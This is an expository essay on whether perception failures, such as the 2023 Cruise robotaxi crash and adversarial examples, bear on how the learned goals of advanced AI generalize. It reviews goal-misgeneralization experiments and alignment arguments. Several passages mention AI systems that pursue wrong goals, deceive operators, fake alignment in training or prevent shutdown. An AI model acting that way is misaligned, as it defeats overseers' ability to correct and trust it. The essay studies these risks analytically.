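# Do perception failures tell us how the goals of advanced AI will generalize?

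## Perception failures, operating envelopes and learned goals

To train a machine-learning system, engineers choose a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers), data or a simulated world, and a way to score its performance. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers until the score is high. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network applies, and working them out from the numbers is difficult and unreliable.

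A perception failure is a wrong reading of an input by such a learned model, as when a driverless car's vision software takes a pedestrian for a vehicle. Some of these failures happen in conditions for which the makers had tested the system and declared it fit. One response is to treat them as lapses of skill, but some people who worry about advanced AI think they may also bear on goals. If training can leave a hidden gap in what a network recognises, they reason, it might also leave one in what the network pursues, and no test would show that either. The terms needed to judge this inference come mostly from self-driving cars and one video game.

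### The operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a system's makers or regulators declare it fit to work. In automated driving, the formal version is the operational design domain. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard vocabulary for the field, defines it as the conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system. These include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. One of the standard's examples is a driverless vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that shuttles parts along fixed roads between a sea port and a distribution centre 30 miles away.

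The case for a vehicle's safety depends on its operating envelope. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. This requires conditions that someone can list and the car can check, such as whether it is dark or whether the lane markings are visible.

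Training data are a finite collection of scenes, mostly of ordinary traffic, with very few of anything else. An envelope of "this city, at any hour, up to 35 mph", by contrast, admits every scene that could occur on those streets, including many that no camera has recorded. Let *E* be the set of inputs that satisfy the listed conditions, and let *p* be the probability distribution that produced the training data. Because only a few coarse variables decide whether an input *x* belongs to *E*, *x* can lie well inside the envelope while *p(x)* is so small that the training set holds nothing like it. Machine-learning researchers call such an input out of distribution.

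A car in this position has no cue to hand over control, because every condition on the list still holds. SAE International counts the moment as normal operation, which it defines to include responses to safety-critical and time-critical events, provided the vehicle is inside its domain and no relevant component has failed.

### Adversarial examples and the long tail

Conditions in use can differ from those in training for several reasons. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention training data that misrepresent the real distribution, a world that changes over time, and deliberate tampering with the inputs.

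Tampering produces adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misreads them but a person does not. In the best-known case, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint, noise-like pattern to a photograph of a panda. The altered picture still looks like a panda to a person, but the image classifier, which had labelled the original correctly, labelled it a gibbon with more confidence than before. Researchers disagree about why such patterns exist, and the answer matters for understanding what networks learn in general.

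A long-tail failure is an error on a rare but natural input, with no adversary involved. The name comes from a plot of situations by frequency, in which a few common ones account for most of the total and the unusual ones form a long tail.

A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 shows how such a failure unfolds. A driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses these documents to reconstruct the events second by second.

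The car was within its operating envelope, at least in place, hour and speed. Less than two months earlier, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) had extended Cruise's driverless passenger service to all of San Francisco, at any hour, at speeds up to 35 mph. The crash happened downtown at 9:29 p.m., and the car's speed peaked at 19.1 mph. Exponent found no hardware failure and no software fault that could have contributed.

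A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the Cruise car's path, where she landed face down 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. The Cruise software had tracked her correctly for more than half a minute, but after the Nissan struck her, the software classified her only intermittently, and for the last time 0.3 seconds before contact. After that, it detected only that something unidentified occupied that patch of road, which was enough to trigger the brakes, but too late. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped in under two seconds.

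The most important perception error occurred at the moment of impact. After a collision, Cruise's software had to determine which part of the car had been hit, because a frontal impact with a pedestrian required an emergency stop and a side impact required a milder response. It located the impact using the positions of objects it had tracked in the preceding instant. In that instant, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had only the woman's raised leg in view, bent up and out towards the adjacent lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

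From that point the car carried out the response Cruise had designed for a side impact, which was to head for the edge of the road and reach a "minimal risk condition", SAE International's term for a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip should not continue. It started moving about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. A mislabelled lane edge in the map contributed, since the car was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to move. It stopped only because her body resisted the motion, which made the wheels turn at different rates and put the car into a degraded mode that made it stop. Without that mode, Koopman notes, the dragging might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

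Exponent found that the loss of the pedestrian's position affected what the car did after the impact. Losing the label "pedestrian" made no difference, because the collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Exponent also doubted that a reasonable human driver could have avoided hitting her, but added that an alert one would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without looking.

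In its heavily redacted report, Exponent describes Cruise's motion-prediction system as deep learning but does not say whether the collision detector was also a learned model. The crash was clearly a perception failure of the whole system, but it is less certain how much of the fault lay in learned components, which limits the case's value as evidence about learned models.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 units of the driverless software, estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive called the event an "edge case", and staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". Koopman thinks developers' sense of which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. Cruise's own figures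 support this view, since at the estimated rate a fleet that covers 100 million miles should expect between one and ten such collisions.

### Lost skill and wrong goals

The Cruise car pulled over when it should not have because its information about the situation was wrong, which is different from having a wrong goal. Cruise's engineers had chosen to have the car pull over after some collisions, and the manoeuvre would have been sensible in a different situation.

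Researchers distinguish two ways a trained agent can fail in new conditions. It may stop acting competently, which is called capability misgeneralization, or it may competently pursue something other than the intended goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

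Their main experiment uses CoinRun, an arcade-style video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still moved skilfully through the level, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

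On every training level, the behaviour that earns the intended reward *R* (get the coin) also satisfies the substitute *R′* (go right), so the training signal never distinguishes them. Which one the agent learns depends on which is easier for that network and algorithm. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some substitute must track the intended goal in training but stop tracking it later. They think almost any real-world problem will meet both conditions. The conditions do not, however, guarantee that the agent will learn the substitute.

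The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right. To test this, the team made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, a component used in training to estimate how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions at the wall. The actor, which chooses the agent's moves, had the same training and the same reward as the critic, but the two learned different substitutes for the coin.

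The agent was not wholly indifferent to the coin, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have. The problem also shrank greatly when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, which gives some hope that better data can fix such errors. But training on 100,000 levels that varied in other respects had not been enough, so somebody had to know that the coin's position needed to vary too.

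Whether the CoinRun failure was inside the operating envelope depends on how the envelope is defined. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure out of distribution, and the position of the coin was new. But a person who looked at the test levels would see ordinary CoinRun levels, and an envelope defined as "CoinRun levels" would include them all. "Goal" also may not be the right word for what this network had. Langosco and colleagues use it for behaviour that looks goal-directed from outside, and they offer a formal test for telling such behaviour from malfunction.

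### The opacity argument

According to the opacity argument, advanced AI is dangerous because we cannot tell what it wants from its workings or its tested behaviour. The argument has four premises.

1. Passing tests in a domain does not fix what a system has learned.
2. This is true of goals as well as skills.
3. Some of the resulting errors will be consistent pursuit of a wrong aim.
4. In a powerful system, consistent pursuit of a wrong aim could be catastrophic.

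Perception failures are most directly relevant to the claim that passing tests does not determine what a system has learned. The panda classifier and the Cruise car both had good records before they failed. According to the report Cruise released, its cars had driven more than five million miles before this first injury to a pedestrian. The defect had been present for some of those miles. The general explanation is underspecification. Many different patterns fit the training data equally well, and success on similar data cannot show which of them the network uses.

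Perception failures are failures of skill, so they offer at most an analogy for failures of goals. A classifier has no goal in any ordinary sense, and Cruise's collision detector did not fail because of a preference. The analogy might hold because one kind of training process produces both recognition and goal pursuit. Langosco and colleagues compare a classifier that relies on an unreliable feature to an agent that relies on a substitute goal, since both work well in training and fail outside it while remaining competent. They turned to game-playing agents because, they say, skill and goal are hard to separate in classifiers. In one of their mazes, the reward in training was a yellow line. When they then offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not settled whether the agent should pursue colour or shape. This is modest but direct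 evidence about goals, and it does not depend on perception failures.

Perception failures give even less support to the claim about consistent pursuit, because a system can repeat an error without pursuing a goal. Cruise's recall covered every unit with the collision software, and any of those cars might have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. But a car that misjudges where a pedestrian is relative to its bumper does not work around obstacles in order to drag her. The CoinRun agent did use its skill at dodging enemies to get to the wrong place, and the third premise is about this use of skill.

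Perception failures are the wrong kind of evidence about the premise on catastrophe, which concerns what a capable system could do with the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that failures of capability risk only accidents due to incompetence, while an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. They suggest that a highly advanced system could deceive its operators or prevent a shutdown.

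## The view that perception failures are only capability flaws

On this view, when a self-driving car misjudges where a pedestrian is or a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon, the failure shows only that the system is not yet good enough at its job. Such failures matter for safety and regulation, but they give no reason to expect a more advanced system to have the wrong goals. Much of the case for this view comes from people who take the danger of wrong goals very seriously but think perception failures have little to do with it.

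### Breaking down and going wrong skilfully

Engineers usually treat robustness as one number, which measures how much worse a system does at its task in new conditions than in training. In the forum post *2-D Robustness*, Vladimir Mikulik (2019) argued for two, one for the system's capabilities and one for its objective. The post grew out of work with Evan Hubinger and others on mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Training selects such a model because it scores well on the objective the engineers chose, but in a new situation either its capabilities or its own objective may fail to carry over.

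Mikulik therefore puts capability and alignment on separate axes, where alignment is the match between the model's objective and the intended one. Like Langosco and colleagues, Mikulik thinks a system that keeps its capability but loses its alignment is more dangerous than one that breaks. So more robustness is not always better, because people might prefer some systems to become totally confused rather than competently pursue the wrong objective.

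*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that measures the difference between a capability failure and a misgeneralised goal. An agent moves through a simulated world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, it learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left its view alone but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward it was getting. Doing nothing or moving at random would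 usually have earned 0 or 1.

The upside-down view, which is the closer match to a perception failure, left the agent harmless, but partly because standing still has no bad consequences in the game. The Cruise car injured someone without having a wrong goal. The argument supports the narrower claim that the harm a broken system does depends on where it happens to break, while a competent system with the wrong goal can steer towards worse situations.

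This argument also does not establish the view it is supposed to support. Mikulik ranks two kinds of failure by how dangerous they are, but a fairly harmless failure can still be evidence that a dangerous one is likely. Mikulik counts both kinds as failures of robustness.

### What improvement does to each kind of error

Perception failures would also matter less if they were temporary. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain why skill and goals might respond differently to progress. They consider an agent that plans with two learned components. A transition model, *p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)*, predicts the state *sₜ* that will follow if the agent takes action *aₜ₋₁* in state *sₜ₋₁*. A reward model, *p(rₜ | sₜ)*, predicts the reward *rₜ* that state *sₜ* will bring. PlaNet, an existing agent, works this way. It generates many sequences of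 actions, predicts the states and total reward each would produce, and shifts its plan towards the sequences with the highest predicted reward.

If engineers improve only the transition model, the agent will blunder less, because its actions will more often have the effects it predicted. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent will also get better at reaching outcomes that people do not want. A delivery robot whose reward model overrates speed and ignores bystanders may do little damage while it keeps getting stuck on kerbs, but much more once it can plan a fast route through a crowd. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures which normally improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

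If this view is right, ordinary commercial work will reduce perception failures, because customers want cars with reliable perception. But it will not fix goals, and it may make wrong goals more harmful. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* concluded that researchers should find out which kind of failure they are looking at before deciding how important and neglected it is.

The example works only because the capability flaw is in the transition model. A reward model also has to recognise states of the world, and if it misidentifies them, the perception error is an error in the goal.

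### Knowing and caring

A system able to outmanoeuvre humanity would have to understand people very well, including what they mean by their instructions. It would recognise a pedestrian and know that its makers did not want it to run her over. If it ran her over anyway, the cause would have to be its goals.

This argument grew out of a thought experiment in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky imagines a machine, the Outcome Pump, that brings about futures that score high on a function its user defines. Someone might use it to get their elderly mother out of a burning building. As a safeguard, the machine gives a hugely negative score to any future in which the user presses a regret button. The machine then produces a future that scores very high on the function, but in which a flaming beam kills the user as they start to reach for the button.

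A natural objection is that the Outcome Pump understands nothing, whereas a superintelligent machine would know what the user really wanted. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that "the genie knows but doesn't care." A system will use its knowledge of human wishes, like any other knowledge, to pursue whatever goal it already has. Programmers also cannot leave the goal for the system to correct later, because they have to set its first goal before it is clever enough to help, and once it is clever enough, it has no reason to exchange that goal for theirs.

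Perception failures can seem beside the point even to people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, of whom Yudkowsky and his colleagues are among the best known. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, who disagrees with them about current AI, summarises their position. In his summary, the difficulty was always to make an AI care about human values, and pointing an AI in any chosen direction is about 99% of the problem. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about superintelligence. Among the common arguments for rushing ahead, the site's *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* lists the idea that a smart enough AI would truly understand the pain of others and would therefore care about them. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the step from understanding to caring.

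Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers never thought the problem was only getting AI to understand what people want, but disagrees with them about large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Barnett thinks these models already do roughly what their users intend, which would be some progress on getting AI to care about what people want as well as understand it.

The argument is weaker when applied to perception. Bensinger had in mind a goal that programmers write down, separate from what the machine later learns, but in a neural network the same training produces both the knowledge and whatever serves as the goal. "Knowing" is also ambiguous, because a system can understand very well what a pedestrian is in general and still fail to recognise the one in front of it.

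### Google DeepMind's line between mistakes and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division. It is Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Its first author, Rohin Shah, also worked on the sphere experiment. The paper defines misalignment as cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will have consequences the developers did not intend. The paper gives the example of an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, not knowing that the line needs maintenance.

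In the paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues focus on misalignment and deliberate misuse, and set mistakes aside. They consider only severe harm, meaning incidents big enough to significantly harm humanity, and think a mistake alone is unlikely to cause it. Mistakes involve no adversary, and ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They see two main exceptions: research in which an AI invents something dangerous without realising it, and military uses, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite extreme stakes.

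Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so much of the remedy is to make AI more capable. Developers can also keep AI away from extreme-stakes decisions, have a separate system check each action before it takes effect, and deploy in stages, which the paper describes as the strategy for self-driving cars. These remedies fit the view that perception failures are an ordinary engineering problem.

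However, the paper uses "know" very broadly. A system counts as knowing about a harm if it causes the harm for an "intrinsic reason", meaning a factor present in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse. The system need not be able to put this factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small model that reads the network's internal activity, to predict it. One of the paper's examples of misalignment is loan software that disproportionately rejects applicants from minority groups because some part of the model responds to their protected status. This software has no long-term plan and perhaps nothing anyone would call a goal.

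Mistakes, by contrast, depend on facts outside the system. For example, an AI might joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but has not said so.

So the paper's distinction between misalignment and mistakes is not a distinction between goals and skill. A detector might learn to recognise pedestrians partly by their upright posture and therefore miss people lying in the road. The reliance on posture is inside the network, a probe might find it, and no designer would endorse it. By the paper's definition, this looks more like misalignment than a mistake. Shah, Irpan and colleagues do not discuss adversarial images when they draw the distinction, but a classifier's reliance on a fragile pattern seems to belong in the same category. The failures they clearly set aside are those in which the system lacked some fact about its surroundings. They also base this exclusion on a judgement about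 the scale of harm, which leaves open whether small perception failures are evidence about larger problems.

### Rewarded for the wrong features

Commenters on *2-D Robustness* argued about this point. One asked whether any failures of capability were not also failures of objective. Another offered the panda picture as an example, arguing that the network is only a classifier and has no inner search for an objective. The first commenter then asked why this should not count as a failure of objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately.

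The best answer in the thread starts from what training rewarded. Engineers commonly train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy loss, which for a single picture is *−log p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct label. Any pattern that raises *p* on the training pictures therefore lowers the loss. Some of these patterns are non-robust features, which predict the right label in the data but which a tiny change to the picture can reverse. The network is rewarded for using them, and nothing in the loss rewards it for withstanding deliberate tampering. The commenter called this an example of Goodharting, in which optimising a measure makes it a poorer guide to what people wanted it to track.

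If that explanation is right, the panda network was good at the task it was trained on, but that task differed from the one people had in mind, so "incompetence" is a misleading word for its failure. The commenter still did not think the network had a wrong objective of its own, and gave robots that plan by searching as a clearer example of incompetence. Such a robot can have exactly the reward function its designers wrote and still do badly in a new setting because its search cannot find a good plan.

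The reply shows that some perception failures are more than capability flaws, at least for adversarial examples that arise in this way. These failures come from a training score that left out something people cared about, and such a score can also give an agent a bad goal. The ranking by danger still holds, since a classifier that relies on fragile patterns doesn't pursue anything. The reply also has less force for long-tail failures in which the system lacked information. Using it to redescribe every lapse of skill as a wrong objective would go too far, as the commenter also thought, although the line is often hard to draw.

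### What evidence could refute

The view rests partly on two conceptual distinctions, one between breaking down and pursuing the wrong aim, and the other between knowing what people want and wanting it. No experiment could overturn these distinctions, though experiments might show that real systems do not fit them neatly.

Anyone who holds this view should expect gross misreadings inside tested conditions to become rare as models improve, and safety engineering to keep the remaining ones from causing severe harm. If highly capable systems kept making such errors, that would be evidence against the view. The view also suggests that if skill improves and goals don't, the remaining errors of very capable systems should look more and more like steady pursuit of the wrong goal.

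In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how consistent models' errors are. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias, the part that repeats across attempts, and variance, the scatter between attempts. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0 to 1, and lower values mean more consistent errors.

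Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. This held even between long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents, and they think it is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

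That would be a problem for anyone who expects lapses of competence to fade and leave goal errors as the main danger. But critics doubt that the measure can support the forecast. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the forum user RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is incoherent, but it could still coherently pursue goals against people's interests. RobertM adds that the Anthropic paper basically assumes away models that scheme and deceive. A second forum post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experimental results are also consistent with other conclusions.

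The measure also counts errors as bias when a model gives the same wrong answer 30 times because of a false belief, even though no wrong goal is involved. The results therefore provide little evidence about goals, but they are evidence against assuming that the errors left over on long, hard tasks will be consistent.

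## The view that learned goals will have the same hidden errors as learned perception

Some researchers think perception failures come from the way engineers train networks, whatever the task. Training fits a function to examples, and that function agrees with human judgment on typical inputs but departs from it on some inputs that random testing almost never finds. If engineers also teach an AI system its values by example, the learned values should have similar errors. The system could then pass every test and still rank some terrible outcome above all the good ones.

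In this argument, "is this a panda?" and "is this a good outcome?" are the same kind of question, because people can often recognise the answer to each but cannot write down a rule for it. The argument does not require a classifier to have a goal.

### Vision as a small version of alignment

*Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (Fort, 2024) makes this case at length. People can recognise a tortoise but can't say exactly how, so engineers teach the skill indirectly, with a large set of labelled pictures. The resulting network matches human judgment very well, both on new pictures and on ones with a lot of random noise. But carefully chosen noise can change the network's label for a picture from tortoise, with 80% confidence, to tank, with 99.999% confidence, while a person still sees a tortoise.

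Fort's explanation is that in a space with very many dimensions, errors can be very numerous yet too rare to meet by chance. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, is a point in a space of about 150,000 dimensions. A fixed set of test pictures samples only typical behaviour, so a network can do very well on it even if it fails at the rare points, which only an active search will find. Fort thinks similar failures are likely with values, because people hold them in a similarly implicit form and engineers convey them to AI systems just as crudely.

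Fort also compares these errors to deceptive alignment, in which a system with the wrong goal behaves well in training to pass. Fixed tests can miss both problems, but the comparison is loose because a deceptive system would have to recognise that it was being tested, while the classifier gives the same wrong answer whether or not it is being tested.

Fort recommends vision as a place to practise because it is narrower than human values and has established benchmarks. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher whom Fort quotes, told an AI safety workshop in 2024 that adversarial machine learning had produced over 9,000 papers in ten years and made no progress. Carlini's talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, offered this history to alignment researchers as a warning. Fort is more hopeful, partly because human vision seems to have no such weak points, and reports a method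 inspired by biology that matched or beat the best existing robustness with 100 to 1,000 times less computing. Carlini's history shows that these errors are hard to remove from classifiers, but it is not evidence that learned values contain them.

### The 2018 exchange about squiggles

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had argued about the same question six years earlier. Christiano had proposed training powerful AI in stages, with trained assistants helping people supervise each stronger system. In a comment on a summary of that plan, Yudkowsky objected to its reliance on gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's numbers in training. He expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles in the learned function that adversarial examples expose in current nets". At a squiggle, an input looks typical of the training data, but the network's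 answer departs from what people intended. Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) later compared the two positions with the experimental evidence.

Yudkowsky accepted that gradient descent could produce human-level intelligence with enough computing power, as natural selection had. But he predicted that when people first tried to build artificial general intelligence this way, competitive methods would still leave squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. He would still have given $1 billion to Ian Goodfellow, one of the researchers behind the panda picture, if Goodfellow could have used it productively on the problem.

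This prediction is compatible with the argument that a superintelligence would understand what people want but not care. A hidden error in the system's learned goal would remain even if the system later came to understand people perfectly.

Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and so more data, to classify every slight alteration of a picture correctly than to classify most pictures correctly. Given enough of both, he thought, "adversarial training would probably be robust to adversarial perturbations." Ordinary training minimises the average loss *L(θ, x, y)*, where *θ* is the network's adjustable numbers, *x* is a picture and *y* is its correct label. Adversarial training minimises the average of max *L(θ, x + δ, y)*, with the maximum taken over the small alterations *δ* that the researchers allow. In practice, it searches for the alteration that raises the loss most for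 each picture, then trains the network to give the altered picture its original label.

Davis thought the experiments published by 2024 gave Christiano's side some support. But whether anyone can remove the squiggles depends on what causes them, and two experiments point to different causes.

### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced many adversarial examples to non-robust features, the fragile but predictive patterns that training rewards a classifier for using. In a task with two classes, the label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, adjusted so that its average is zero. It is useful if the average of *y·f(x)* is at least some positive number *ρ*, so that it tends to point towards the correct label. It is robust if it remains useful when an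 adversary makes the worst allowed alteration *δ* to each picture, so that the average of min *y·f(x + δ)* is still at least some positive number *γ*. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

To show that networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look completely mislabelled to a person. They might take a photograph of a dog, alter it slightly so that an ordinary classifier called it a cat, and label it "cat". They trained new networks only on these altered images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new networks would have learned nothing useful about real cats.

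The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection. They chose the wrong labels in two ways, either at random or by a fixed rule under which, for example, every dog became a cat. The networks had the following accuracy on ordinary test photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
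| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gave the lowest score but the best evidence. With random labels, the alteration can shift visible features slightly towards the new label, and Gabriel Goh found that this accounted for a small amount of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from visible shapes would label real dogs as cats and score very badly, so to reach 43.7% the network had to learn largely from patterns that no person could see.

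In a further experiment, the researchers edited photographs to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way was accurate and much more robust. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

The explanation also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the better a design learned from the relabelled photographs, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled networks of that design. Davis points out that unrelated, hastily written programs would be unlikely to share a bug, but networks that learn from similar data can easily pick up the same useful pattern.

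The paper's title overstates its claim. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) told critics they had not meant that adversarial examples can never be bugs. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that were bugs. They did not transfer to other networks, and training a network on them did not help it classify ordinary pictures. Engstrom and colleagues maintained only that fixing bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples as long as the data contain useful but fragile patterns.

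### Errors among the most ordinary inputs

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found hidden errors in a task whose data contain no such misleading patterns. The data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network had to determine which sphere a point was on. A person who knew the setup would measure the distance from the centre. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors when tested on 10 million random points from each sphere.

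They then searched for errors by starting at a random point and moving it step by step in the direction that most increased the network's loss. After each step they put the point back on its own sphere, so the correct answer never changed and random sampling could have produced every point they reached. They still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

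The Cruise car failed in a scene that its makers had barely considered. The errors on the sphere are different, because random sampling is equally likely to produce any point on it. The points the model gets wrong lie within even the strictest operating limits, and no check for unusual inputs would flag them.

A simpler network shows how a rule can be badly wrong yet almost perfectly accurate. It computes the sum of *αᵢzᵢ²*, where *zᵢ* is the point's coordinate along axis *i* and *αᵢ* is a learned weight, and classifies the point as on the outer sphere if the sum is more than 1. The rule is perfect only if all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, this network also made no errors on 10 million samples from each sphere, yet at least 325 of its weights were outside that range. A typical point has small coordinates along every axis, so the effects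 of weights that are too high and too low cancel out. The network misclassifies points that lie almost entirely along one axis with a bad weight, but random sampling practically never produces such points.

With 50 million training points, the simpler network learned a perfect set of weights, which fits Christiano's guess about capacity and data. But when Gilmer and colleagues started a network with correct weights and kept training it, errors appeared after 1,000 steps. Training lowers the average loss, which can fall while the worst case gets much worse.

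They also proved a limit that applies to any model on this task. If a model gets a share *μ* of the inner sphere wrong in *n* dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − *μ*)/√*n*, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only roughly doubles it. This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any equator, so even a small region of errors around a pole has to reach almost to the equator.

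Real pictures are not spread evenly over spheres, so the limit may not apply to them. For a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues described a region that held 1% of the data but was on average 6.59 away from a typical digit. An ordinary network with a lower error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry didn't force the errors to be that close, so better training could push them further away.

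Later theory has not settled the question either. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable for some kinds of widely spread data, even for perfect classifiers, and a proof that they are avoidable if the data in each class are concentrated enough. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a different method, based on distances between points, that classifies the spheres almost perfectly even under attack, with only a modest amount of data. Since the task allows a robust solution, the errors on the spheres come from how these networks learn.

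### Whether real patterns make goals more predictable

The two explanations lead to different predictions about goals. If hidden errors come from useful patterns in the data, they will be fairly regular. Systems that learn from similar data will tend to share them, so researchers who find an error in one system can look for it in the next, and may be able to remove it by changing the data. Davis describes this as gradient descent being "too smart" rather than "too dumb". If this explanation is right, goals would be more predictable than the phrase "weird squiggles" suggests. Networks of different designs also picked up similar patterns, which weakens the separate argument that training picks more or less arbitrarily among the many functions that fit the data.

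Errors like those on the spheres should be less regular, since nothing in the data favours one bad axis over another, so researchers would find it harder to predict where they lie. But a better-suited network with enough data can eliminate these errors, as the simpler network did. More data of the same kind would not eliminate a non-robust feature, because the feature would still predict the label.

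However, a regular error can still be impossible to foresee. Ilyas and colleagues detected the patterns by training and attacking networks, and nobody could have found these patterns by looking through the photographs. The same could happen with values. Suppose people rate an AI system's answers and, without realising it, give higher ratings to confident ones. A network that learns to predict the ratings will then rely on confidence, and more ratings from the same people will only reinforce this. It could predict the ratings perfectly and still be wrong about what the raters wanted. People can at least name confidence once they notice it, but other patterns in the ratings might be as hard to see as the one added to the panda.

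Even if these patterns turned out to be real features of the world, that would not help much with goals. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, considers whether non-robust features are genuine properties of objects that people lack the acuity to perceive. It cites experiments in which people shown certain kinds of adversarial picture agreed with the machine's label more often than chance. If the features are real, a classifier that uses them may not be making a mistake. A goal based on them could still be wrong, because a pattern can be real without being what people care about.

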